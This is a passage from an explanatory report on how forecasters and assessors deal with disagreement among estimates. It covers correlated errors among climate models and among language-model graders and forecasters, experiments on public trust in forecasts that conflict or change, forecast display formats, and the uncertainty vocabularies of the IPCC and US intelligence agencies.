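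One remedy is to give related models less weight. Kuma and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which weighting models by accuracy improved the average but worsened the estimate of its uncertainty, while weighting by dependence improved both. Their own weights reduced the difference between two generations of models in how much warming they predict when carbon dioxide rises.

Reducing the weight of similar models may penalise them for being right, since two models may give similar results because both are close to the truth. Institutes may also copy a model because it is good. These cases cannot be distinguished from shared mistakes by output alone, so Kuma and colleagues examined where the code came from. They also note that the simpler rule of one model per institute can discard models that differ, while counting shared code twice when more than one institute uses it.

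### Do different language models make different mistakes?

AI evaluators increasingly use several language models to grade answers or forecast events, hoping that models from different developers will make different mistakes. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly doesn't support this hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both models were accurate. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. In one test, two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

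Shared errors limit what voting can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote missed some of those answers because the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Model graders show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent graders, and adding more similar graders would never raise that number above about 2.6. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.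 Choosing graders from different developers didn't help much, because the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them.

More accurate models can be even more alike in their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had graders choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels.

| Graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
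|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten graders, from five small open models with two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

These results are for 400 pairs of responses. On a larger set, the ten small graders had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent graders.

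The effective number of graders doesn't measure how accurate a panel is. The three leading models counted as only 1.4 graders but had the most accurate majority vote, because each was much more accurate than the small models. The mixed panel did best on a second test, about safety, where the leading models were less accurate.

The effective number is more useful for judging how strong the evidence is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the graders preferred one set of responses. In up to 28% of samples, the preference was statistically significant if every vote counted as separate evidence, but not if each pair counted once. The figure was 2% or less for two of the four categories of question, so how often the counting method matters depends heavily on the task.

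Some of the measured correlation may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, every grader that answers correctly is marked wrong, so they seem to share an error. Hossain and colleagues tested this on the ten small graders by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. The effect could be larger for the leading models because they make few genuine mistakes.

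When several graders make the same mistakes, their median is no safer than a single grader's answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median answer of three language models matched another grader's answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that grader was confident and wrong.

Forecasts of real events are closer to the town's problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, at which three forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. On this measure, two forecasters who correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads on every flip would have a correlation of 1. The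 figure therefore overstates how much the models share avoidable errors. All three models are also several generations old now.

Because errors are so correlated, an evaluator choosing another forecaster should consider how correlated its errors are with those of the current forecasters, as well as its accuracy. Suppose a forecaster has an error variance of 1. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate forecaster reduces the variance only to 0.95 if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them with those of a worse forecaster, whose error variance is 1.5, reduces it to 0.625 if their errors are uncorrelated. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that in a 2025 forecasting tournament, Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

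### What if there is no correct answer?

All of these studies measured errors against a known answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) used a task without one. The researchers gave 16 models from ten families short descriptions of 15 fictional psychotherapy patients and asked each model to explain the case as an experienced supervisor would. Therapists of different schools can reasonably interpret such cases differently, so the researchers expected models to disagree here if they did anywhere. Each model wrote about each case 30 times, and 7,082 texts remained after the researchers removed faulty ones.

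To measure how varied the texts were, the researchers:

1. converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning
2. calculated the similarity between every pair of texts written in the same run
3. calculated the Vendi Score from the table of similarities, which gives an effective number of different texts.

The score for two texts is 1 if they are identical, 1.22 if their similarity is 0.9, and 2 if their similarity is zero.

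The 16 models produced the equivalent of 1.69 different texts on average. This number is hard to interpret alone because all the texts followed the same format and discussed the same patient, which makes any two of them similar. For comparison, the researchers took 16 texts about each case from a single model, and these were equivalent to 1.43 different texts. Using 16 models instead of one thus added only about a quarter of a text. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the single model received its instructions in a different order across runs, which probably made its texts more varied.

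This measures how similar the writing is and doesn't show that the models were wrong. It would also be risky to treat the remaining disagreement as a sign of a difficult case, because cases written to allow several interpretations produced no more variety than the others. However, nobody had independently checked that those cases were more open to interpretation.

Which model stood out also depended on the rest of the panel. In an earlier test with three models, GPT-4o was the most unusual in 67% of runs. Among the sixteen, it was the most unusual in only 20%, behind two models that had not been in the smaller panel. Whether an estimate is an outlier can therefore depend as much on the other estimates as on the estimate itself.

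### An AI investment council

Even if forecasts that agree have smaller errors, the forecasters' skill may not be the reason. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) examined this using forecasts from iPulse AI, an investment research platform that had used ten configurations of Google's Gemini models to predict the returns of shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets. The configurations represented seven investment frameworks, such as looking for undervalued companies or for disruptive technology. Three frameworks had two configurations each, so Ramdowar averaged each pair first to give every framework equal weight. He then used the average of the seven forecasts as the combined forecast and their standard deviation as the measure of disagreement.

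The study covered 232 assets in four batches of forecasts issued between April and July 2026, which gave 928 outcomes about three months later. Ramdowar sorted the forecasts in each batch into four equal groups by disagreement. He also calculated the error of a forecast that the price would not change.

| Disagreement within the council | Council's average error (percentage points) | Error of the no-change forecast | Difference |
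|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | +0.41 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 | +0.05 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 | +0.29 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | −0.10 |

Agreement within the council predicted smaller errors, but it did not show when the council's advice was more or less useful than no advice. The council's error doubled from the quarter of cases with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most. The error of a no-change forecast, which ignores the council, rose by slightly more, because disagreement identified assets whose prices were about to move a lot. Over all 928 outcomes, the council's average error was 15.15 points and the no-change forecast's was 14.99.

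The likely explanation is that the frameworks disagreed more about assets whose prices had recently been volatile, and this volatility was visible beforehand. Choosing the least volatile quarter of assets gave an average error of 7.97 points, compared with 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. This advantage almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out the first batch, so it may not hold generally. The council also did not clearly beat the no-change forecast on the least volatile assets.

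The apparent benefit of agreement about direction came from the rule used to pool the forecasts. When at least six of the seven frameworks predicted the same direction, the council's average forecast had the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% otherwise. A single large forecast can outweigh several small ones in an average, and this happened only when the frameworks disagreed. When Ramdowar took a majority vote of the frameworks instead, the figure for cases with less agreement rose from 44% to 54%.

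These results warrant caution. Ramdowar founded the company that develops the platform and has a commercial interest in it, although the findings are hardly favorable to it. The four forecast periods overlap, so one swing in the markets could affect several of them. All the configurations used Gemini models. Most of the council's forecasts were also close to zero (half were within about 3.2 points of it), so its errors could rarely differ much from those of the no-change forecast. Agreement may still have a small benefit, but before reporting that close estimates had smaller errors, an evaluator should check whether a trivial forecast shows the same pattern.

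Ramdowar summarises a related result from economics, in which Lahiri and Sheng (2010) showed that disagreement among forecasters does not capture all the uncertainty about future shocks that affect every forecast. Suppose ten economists forecast inflation of between 2.0% and 2.3%, and then a war doubles the price of oil. All ten will be wrong by a similar amount, and the narrow range of their forecasts did not reflect that risk. Forecasters can agree closely when uncertainty is large, even if they work separately and share no data or faulty models, because none of them can foresee the shock. Glas (2020), whom Ramdowar also cites, found that the link between disagreement and uncertainty depends on the setting and on how researchers measure both.

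### When is disagreement still a useful signal?

Disagreement can be a good guide to which results need checking. Kohli's nine graders were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Those figures imply about 280 wrong verdicts, about 251 of them on disputed items. A person who reviewed only the disputed items could therefore have caught nearly nine-tenths of the errors, but would have had to check two-thirds of the items. The reviewer would also have missed 29 unanimous mistakes, whereas nine independent graders of the same accuracy would have made almost no unanimous mistakes.

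Disagreement between estimates is most informative when there is one correct answer, the estimates were made separately, and errors in past cases were larger when estimates disagreed. It can also show the officer that someone has evidence the others lack, which agreement would not reveal.

To judge how much weight to give future agreement, the town could estimate ρ from the services' past errors in forecasting ordinary water levels, which can be measured every day. But this estimate may be too low for floods. On dry days, the errors may come mostly from each service's own river model, while in a great storm they may come mostly from the rainfall forecast that all three share.

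## How do people respond to one number, a range, or forecasts that disagree?

The duty officer could publish a single probability for tomorrow's flood, a range of 1–40%, or the three services' separate estimates. Experiments with everyday weather forecasts suggest that people who see forecasters disagree are less likely to stop trusting all of them than officials often fear. People do feel less sure of their own decisions when forecasts differ.

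### Two forecasts of the same snowstorm

In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) asked 349 psychology students at the University of Washington to advise schools on whether to close for snow. In each of 24 imaginary weeks, students saw two providers' forecasts for the next day and had to advise closing if they expected at least 6 inches. They lost 2 points each time they advised closing, and 6 points if they advised staying open and at least 6 inches fell. Each student started with 120 points and received $1 for every 4 points above 72 at the end.

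The two forecasts were identical in half of the main trials. In the other half, they differed by 2 inches and fell on opposite sides of the 6-inch threshold, so one implied closing and the other staying open.

| Measure | Forecasts agreed | Forecasts differed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the forecast before the outcome (1–6) | 3.11 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in one's own decision (1–6) | 3.27 | 2.93 |
| Gap between the least and the most snow that would not be surprising | 2.7 inches | 3.2 inches |
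| Share of decisions to close | 57% | 63% |

**Trust** fell slightly when the forecasts differed, but the overall difference was no longer significant once students learned how much snow had fallen. Accuracy mattered far more, with trust after the outcome averaging 3.51 if the forecaster had been right and 2.40 if the forecast had been 2 inches off. Students trusted a forecaster who was wrong slightly more if the other one had disagreed (2.49) than if both had made the same mistake (2.31). Su and colleagues suggest that students who saw a disagreement expected a wider range of outcomes, which made the error seem less bad.

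Students' confidence in their own choice fell about twice as much as their trust in the forecasters, so they could doubt their choice while trusting the forecasters almost as much as before.

Decisions became more cautious when forecasts disagreed. That was sensible in this game, because the cost–loss rule favours closing when the chance of at least 6 inches is above 2/6, or 33%. That much snow fell in half of the main trials, whatever the forecasts had been, so closing was always the better bet. Students finished with an average of 72.3 points, almost exactly what they would have had by closing every week. If heavy snow had come in only 10% of weeks, staying open would have lost an average of 0.6 points a week and closing 2, so the extra caution would have lowered their scores. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement makes people more cautious, but not whether that caution is justified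 in general.

### Changing a forecast or getting it wrong

Forecasters face a similar worry when new data contradict an earlier forecast. On a Wednesday in October 2016, they warned that extreme winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the chance had clearly fallen, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved out to sea, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) describes this case and reports three experiments on whether people mind a changed forecast more than a wrong one.

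Students again advised schools on closing, but this time a single provider forecast Wednesday's snow twice, on Monday and on Tuesday. The students rated their trust from 1 to 6 after learning the outcome.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Forecast unchanged | Forecast changed | Final forecast right | Final forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.21 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.32 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.03 |
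| 3 | 158 | 3.40 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.00 |

Changing the forecast lowered trust by 0.14 to 0.35 points, and getting it wrong lowered trust by 0.39 to 0.45 points. Changes lowered trust most in the third experiment, probably because every change there crossed the 6-inch threshold and so reversed the advice.

A forecaster with new data must either correct the forecast and look inconsistent or keep a forecast that is likely to be wrong. In the first two experiments, students trusted forecasts that changed but were accurate significantly more than forecasts that stayed the same but were wrong (3.25 against 2.96, and 3.29 against 3.10). In the third, the gap was only 3.21 against 3.11, which could be due to chance. None of the experiments gives forecasters a reason to withhold a correction to preserve trust.

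Students mostly relied on Tuesday's forecast rather than Monday's, although nobody told them it was more reliable. Each extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by about 0.8 inches, compared with about 0.1 inches for Monday's. Monday's forecast still affected some decisions. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students closed the schools 9% of the time if Monday's was also 4 inches and 23% of the time if it was different.

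### Does adding a probability help?

Burgeno and Joslyn repeated the test with more realistic forecasts in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (2023). They adapted 130 pairs of forecasts from a snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017 and analysed the responses of 398 students. Half the students saw only the expected snow depth. The others also saw the probability of at least 6 inches, which the researchers had adjusted to be well calibrated.

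The probabilities raised average trust from 3.82 to 3.99 out of 6 and reduced the loss of trust when a forecast was wrong. They also helped students tell when closing a school was worthwhile. In about 65% of errors, a student kept a school open when closing was the better bet. The overall gain was small, with the average shortfall from the best available choice falling from 1.47 points to 1.43.

Larger changes between Monday and Tuesday slightly increased trust, which surprised the researchers. This effect may be specific to this storm, so it is too little to conclude that forecasters generally gain trust by changing their forecasts. The forecast rose in 61% of the changed pairs, and in 72% of those cases the final snowfall was even higher, so a change often looked like a correct reading of the trend. Only 31% of the changes crossed the 6-inch line.

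Probabilities seem to help only if they are calibrated. In the first of Burgeno's experiments, half the students saw probabilities between 30% and 60%, but 6 inches of snow fell half the time regardless of the stated probability. Those probabilities had no significant effect on trust.

The wider research supports giving probabilities more strongly than many forecasters expect. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the Met Office, relies heavily on a survey by Ripberger and colleagues (2022) that identified 327 relevant studies. Nearly all the studies that bear on the question found that people decide better, trust the forecast more or understand it better when given a probability instead of a flat statement. Words alone are less reliable, because people read them differently for different hazards. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% will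 probably take the same words about a hurricane to mean closer to 10–15%. The review therefore recommends putting the number next to the word.

The direction of change also affects how people interpret a risk level. A moderate risk causes more concern if it was low yesterday than if it was high. NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth probably worried people less when it fell past 1.5% than when it was at a similar level but rising.

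### Vague agreement or precise conflict?

Researchers distinguish vagueness from conflict. Two services that both put the chance of a flood somewhere between 1% and 40% are vague but agree, while two that give precise estimates of 1% and 40% conflict. The range is the same in both cases, but Smithson (1999) found that people generally dislike conflict more than vagueness, a preference known as conflict aversion.

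Cabantous and colleagues (2011) looked for the same pattern among professionals. They gave insurers estimates of the risk of fires, floods and hurricanes from two modelling firms. The firms either agreed on a single figure, agreed on a range, or gave conflicting figures at opposite ends of the range. For catastrophic risks such as floods, insurers tended to charge higher premiums when the firms conflicted. For house fires, they did the opposite and charged more when the firms agreed on a range. Conflict aversion is therefore not universal, but it appeared for the hazards most like those a warning service deals with.

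These results seem to clash with the snow experiments, in which disagreement did little lasting damage to trust, mostly because the researchers measured different things. Smithson's finding is about which kind of information people prefer, and the insurers set a price. Su and colleagues measured trust, confidence and decisions, and compared precise forecasts that agreed with precise forecasts that didn't. Their students never saw two providers agree on a range, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have preferred that.

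The studies agree fairly well where they overlap. People can dislike a disagreement between forecasts and still use the information in it. Before they knew the outcome, the students also trusted conflicting forecasts less and felt less confident. They responded by closing more schools, much as the insurers charged more when estimates of flood risk conflicted.

The two lines of research support different choices about what the town should publish. Conflict aversion favors a range of 1–40%, which residents would probably find more comfortable than three competing numbers. But the services haven't agreed on that range. The service at 1% may think 40% is absurd, and publishing a range would make a disagreement between precise estimates look like shared uncertainty. An emergency planner who saw the range would have no reason to ask what the 40% service knows. A range would be a fair summary if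 the services discussed their estimates and each accepted all of it as plausible.

#### Do people average what advisers tell them?

If the town publishes all three estimates, residents will have to combine them somehow. Burgeno summarises work by Budescu and Yu (2007), in which people who received conflicting advice from several financial advisers made estimates close to the simple average. Students who saw two snow forecasts also came close to averaging them, but leaned very slightly towards the higher one.

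Residents who averaged 1%, 10% and 40% would get 17%, which is "high" on the town's scale. If the officer had used the median and published "moderate" beside the three estimates, many readers might have arrived at a different level from the official one. The studies involved financial forecasts and inches of snow, so it is a guess that people also average probabilities of a rare event.

Residents who average the estimates also can't allow for data the services share unless someone tells them about it. If they knew, they might well use the information. The students who saw successive forecasts gave most of the weight to the newer one, so people stop weighting forecasts equally when they have a reason to think one is better.

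### The hurricane cone and individual tracks

A display can change what people think a forecast means even when the data are the same. In one of several hurricane map experiments reviewed by Yang and colleagues, Ruginski and colleagues (2016) showed people either a cone of uncertainty or a set of individual tracks. People expected more damage when the cone was wider, apparently because they mistook uncertainty about the storm's path for strength. The width of the official cone is based on past forecast errors, so it doesn't indicate how strong a particular storm will be.

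People who saw individual tracks made a different mistake by expecting less damage and seeing less uncertainty. In other experiments, people treated the tracks as the limits of what could happen. A resident between two tracks may feel safe only because no line crosses the house. Witt and Clegg (2022) found that people were less likely to evacuate when they saw moving displays of individual tracks. Boone and colleagues (2018) found that people intended more strongly to evacuate if their homes were inside the cone.

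### Ten epidemic forecasts or their median?

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes epidemic forecasts from many teams, along with an ensemble forecast that takes their median. Yang and colleagues tested displays of the full set and of the median, using ten real forecasts of COVID-19 cases in a county. Each forecast had a best guess and bands for its 50% and 95% intervals, so readers of the full set could see how unsure each team was and how far the teams agreed. The median forecast also had bands, but they didn't show the disagreement between teams.

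In the first experiment, 309 American adults advised hypothetical friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school. The friends considered school too risky above 300 new cases per 100,000 people.

| First display | Average width of the 95% interval people gave | Advised sending the child |
|---|---|---|
| All ten forecasts | 414 cases | 37.5% |
| Median forecast only | 256 cases | 49.0% |
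| Both together | 305 cases | 55.4% |

People who saw all ten forecasts gave wider intervals and more cautious advice than people who saw only the median, probably because two teams' unusually high forecasts stood out on the chart. The difference in interval width is less certain than the difference in advice, because it was significant in some statistical tests but not in one based on ranks.

The researchers then showed the other display to everyone who had seen only one. The groups' estimates of case numbers became similar, but their advice hardly changed. Of those who had started with all ten forecasts, 36.5% would now send the child, compared with 47.1% of those who had started with the median. If a website opens with one display and puts the other behind a link, the first display may therefore still influence readers who follow the link.

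A second experiment varied the order of the ten forecasts shown to 316 adults, who had to decide whether to advise flu vaccination. People's 95% intervals averaged 839 hospital admissions wide when the forecasts were sorted by uncertainty, compared with 657 when the order was random. Adding the median removed the difference. More than nine in ten people in every group initially advised vaccination, so the order could hardly have affected the decision.

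Yang and colleagues recommend showing the full set of forecasts and the median together by default. That is reasonable, but they used only one set of ten forecasts, and its outliers were all high. A set with low outliers might have reassured people instead. Showing individual forecasts also doesn't have a consistent effect on how uncertain the future looks. In the hurricane studies, individual tracks made it look less uncertain, whereas individual epidemic forecasts made it look more uncertain.

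### How many forecasts do people look at?

In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, Georgia Tech and Northeastern University let people choose how much disagreement between forecasts to see. In the study, 192 online workers played the operator of an electricity grid in an area with a high risk of wildfire. They had to cut the power if they expected winds above 50 miles per hour, which could bring down live lines and start a fire. Each of the 34 trials began with one forecast on a chart, and participants could add up to 19 more before deciding.

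When extra forecasts were free, people looked at five or six on average. They sensibly looked at more when a quarter or half of the full set crossed the danger threshold than when the answer was obvious. Whether they saw the highest, lowest or middle forecast first had no significant effect on their decisions.

This changed when each forecast cost one cent. Many participants then decided after seeing only the first forecast, and those who saw the lowest one first cut the power less often than other paying participants. The second forecast would have been worth buying for them, because it was always the highest in the set and leaving the power on in dangerous winds cost 25 cents. Among participants who saw the lowest forecast first, those who rarely bought another left the power on in 69% of the trials with dangerous winds, compared with 34% for the rest. Their average bonus was minus 15 cents,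 compared with 81 cents for the rest.

Only 19 of the 144 participants who saw the forecasts in a non-random order could describe that order. If a warning service always put its most reassuring estimate first, most readers probably wouldn't notice, and those who stopped reading after the first one would underestimate the danger.

The researchers acknowledge that order mattered in the paid version of their study but not in the free one, so testing only one version would have led them to a different conclusion. They also doubt that a small charge would deter real grid operators, who can plan and pay for better information years before an emergency. For the public, the more likely equivalent of the charge is a click or a second page.

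### Ice forecasts for experts and non-experts

*Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) compared 79 forecasters and academics with 59 other people, who were members of the public or used forecasts at work. Each participant chose a ship to carry vegetables across an icy strait. A small ship cost £1,000 but could not get through ice more than a metre thick, and if it failed, the spoiled vegetables would cost another £8,000. A large ship cost £5,000 and could get through any likely thickness of ice. The forecasts gave a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of ice more than a metre thick and appeared as a sentence, ten separate lines, a fan of shaded bands or a series of box plots.

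The format changed how uncertain people thought the forecast was. They gave the widest range of possible thickness, 1.9 metres on average, after seeing the ten lines. This may be partly because the lines showed the full range of the forecasts, whereas the fans and box plots showed only the middle 80%. But people also saw less uncertainty in the fans than in the box plots, even though both covered the same range.

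Format had no significant effect on which ship people chose. On average, experts made the economically rational choice 1.81 times out of three and non-experts 1.67 times, when guessing would have given 1.5. These scores may be unreliable because the researchers put the break-even chance at 56%, but the costs they describe imply 50%, since the large ship costs £4,000 more and avoids a loss of £8,000. When the forecast was 50%, both ships had the same expected cost, so one of the three "rational" answers was arbitrary. The study is better evidence that format affects perceived uncertainty than that it has no effect on decisions.

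### Who does worse with more information?

Members of the public tend to like complex forecasts less than professionals do. *Major Risks, Uncertain Outcomes* describes focus groups and surveys in West Virginia and Maryland that tested ensemble river forecasts from the US National Weather Service. Residents reacted less favourably to every version than emergency managers and water managers did. Emergency managers preferred the revised charts, and features such as interactive text boxes and forecasters' notes made the forecasts easier to understand.

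People can dislike a chart and still make good decisions with it. In the epidemic experiment, Yang and colleagues found no relation between how participants rated their own skill with numbers and how uncertain they judged the forecasts to be. About 19% of participants gave at least one answer that made no sense, such as expecting fewer than 300 cases while choosing 900 to 1,200 as the most likely range. Removing these participants changed the results little.

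There is therefore little evidence that extra information harms a particular group. Mylne notes that less numerate people rely more on the story around a forecast and more numerate people on the number, which is a reason to give both. The review also warns of information overload. Earlier research cited by Matzen and colleagues found that people's trust and their ability to predict a trend improved as a chart included more forecasts, but with little gain beyond six to nine. Three flood estimates are well below that range. The online workers who decided after seeing a single forecast clearly did worst in these experiments.

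### Do the results apply to rare catastrophes?

Most of the evidence on trust comes from psychology students at one university, who played a game for a few dollars at most. The game is a bigger weakness in this evidence than the students' age, which may matter less than expected. Burgeno and Joslyn cite research in which college students and a broader population were similarly able to use probabilities to make better decisions.

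The effect of disagreement on trust faded only after students learned the outcome, which they did every week. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town before a once-in-a-century flood, or whether to raid a compound where Osama bin Laden might be living, doesn't get 24 rounds of practice. The ratings students gave before learning the outcome are a better guide for such decisions, and in those ratings disagreement reduced trust slightly and confidence more.

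Officials can also wait, which the students could not. According to Yang and colleagues, Demeritt and colleagues (2007) found that experts who saw sets of individual flood forecasts were more likely to "wait and see" before issuing evacuation orders, which is close to the opposite of what the students did. Waiting made sense for asteroid 2024 YR4, but it could be a terrible choice when a river will peak before morning.

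Evidence from a real disaster also weighs against the student results. Research after Hurricane Katrina suggested that conflicting evacuation orders made some African American residents of New Orleans take the danger less seriously and contributed to their reluctance to leave. The study relied on people's later recollections, and it concerned conflicting instructions, which may do more harm than conflicting forecasts. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that disagreement will make people more careful when their lives are at risk.

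Some of the findings probably hold for officials as well as students. People notice when forecasts differ and infer that the outcome is uncertain. Their next step probably depends on whether they can wait, how much a mistake would harm them and whether anyone has told them what to do. The town should give residents only one instruction, though it could publish three different probabilities tonight.

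## How do climate and intelligence assessors report disagreement?

Climate panels and intelligence agencies write long reports for officials, so they can explain how far their experts disagree and why. A weather warning has room for only a colour and a few lines of text. The panels and agencies also have formal rules that separate likelihood from confidence, but officials may still read only the main conclusion.

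### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments. For its 2013–14 reports, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave authors two scales. To state their confidence in a finding, the authors of a chapter:

1. grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency
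2. grade the agreement between sources as low, medium or high
3. combine the two grades into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence.

The IPCC may base likelihoods on statistics, model results or expert judgement. Its term "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence has no percentage because the IPCC defines it as a qualitative measure of whether a finding is valid.

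A single confidence level can still hide the reason for doubt. Robust evidence with low agreement and limited evidence with high agreement might both be rated "medium confidence", although the first calls for finding out why the studies conflict and the second calls for more studies. Under the guidance, authors should write a traceable account of the evidence and agreement behind each finding, where a reader could see the difference. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the sources share errors, as many climate models do.

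### Climate sensitivity in 2013 and 2021

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. In 2007 the IPCC put it at 2 to 4.5°C, with about 3°C most likely. In 2013 the panel lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate. Making Science Public (2013) pointed out that a footnote explained the missing estimate by saying that studies and lines of evidence did not agree on a value. Estimates based on the warming recorded since the nineteenth century tended to be lower than those from most climate models.

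The 2013 range matched one that a US panel published in 1979. One explanation on Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, is that the 1979 range was far too narrow for what scientists knew then, since it relied on physical intuition and two early models. Scientists had far more evidence by 2013, but readers could not tell that from the range alone, which is a good reason to state confidence separately.

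Because the panel withheld a best estimate, users had to choose their own. The midpoint of 1.5 to 4.5°C is 3°C, the figure the panel had just withdrawn. Some argued for lower values. Forster wrote in *Comments on the GWPF climate sensitivity report* that the methods behind one such argument probably gave underestimates, and that even its own figures implied warming of about 3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if emissions continued as usual.

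In 2021 the IPCC again gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The range was narrower in large part because scientists had worked out why the evidence conflicted, and also because they had learned more about how clouds respond to warming. Parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed little, which had probably held down the global total temporarily. Recorded warming was therefore weak evidence against a high sensitivity, though still good evidence against a very low one. An earlier article on Skeptical Science had made related criticisms of the low estimates, including that they depended on the choice of data.

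Once the lines of evidence no longer conflicted, combining them narrowed the range. Suppose three lines each give a climate sensitivity of 3°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. Any one of them leaves a 7% chance that the sensitivity is above 4.5°C. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.58°C, and that chance falls to about 0.5%. Real lines of evidence are not fully independent, so combining them narrows the range less. The panel also gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit and only medium confidence in the upper one.

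### The "hot model" problem

The climate models available for the 2021 report had sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C, averaging about 3.7°C. If the panel had weighted every model equally, its best estimate would have been 0.7°C higher. But some of the most sensitive models simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded, or too much cooling in the last ice age. Hausfather and colleagues (2022) called this the "hot model" problem and warned other researchers against averaging all the models as if they were equally credible.

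The spread of the models was also a poor measure of uncertainty because nobody had chosen the models to represent it. Institutes contribute the models they have, so related hot models can raise the average and widen the spread without adding much evidence. The IPCC did not use the models' sensitivities to set its assessed range, and it used that range and observed warming to adjust the models' temperature projections.

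### What does "likely" mean?

In 1951, US intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". Collins retells in *Words of estimative probability* how Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote the estimate, asked members of the board responsible for such estimates what the phrase meant. Kent took it to mean about 65%, but their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

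Defining probability terms does not fully prevent readers from misinterpreting them. Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed IPCC statements to people in 24 countries, who generally interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term helped, which is consistent with the Met Office review's advice on weather forecasts.

US agencies were slow to adopt a common standard, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had experimented with percentages in 1976. According to the National Intelligence University, several estimates, including the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, used confidence terms without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required checks on how analysts express uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The directive's 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence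 (ODNI), divides probabilities from 1% to 99% into seven bands, each with fixed terms. ODNI reapproved the standards in 2023.

The American bands don't match the IPCC's, so the same word can mean different things to someone who reads both kinds of report.

| Probability | US intelligence term | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | very unlikely | unlikely |
| 40% | unlikely | about as likely as not |
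| 60% | likely | about as likely as not |
| 85% | very likely | likely |

Fixed terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) criticized an older version of the American scale because "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. The 2015 directive defines "remote" as 1–5%, which leaves no term for anything rarer.

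The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule, and a reader could easily take it to mean that an attack is almost certain. Analysts should say that an attack is likely, then explain in another sentence how good their sources are. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that even analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence.

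ODNI also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies and, where appropriate, to identify what new evidence would change a judgement. Agencies recorded their disagreements before the directive existed, most famously over Iraq.

### The dissents on Iraq's weapons

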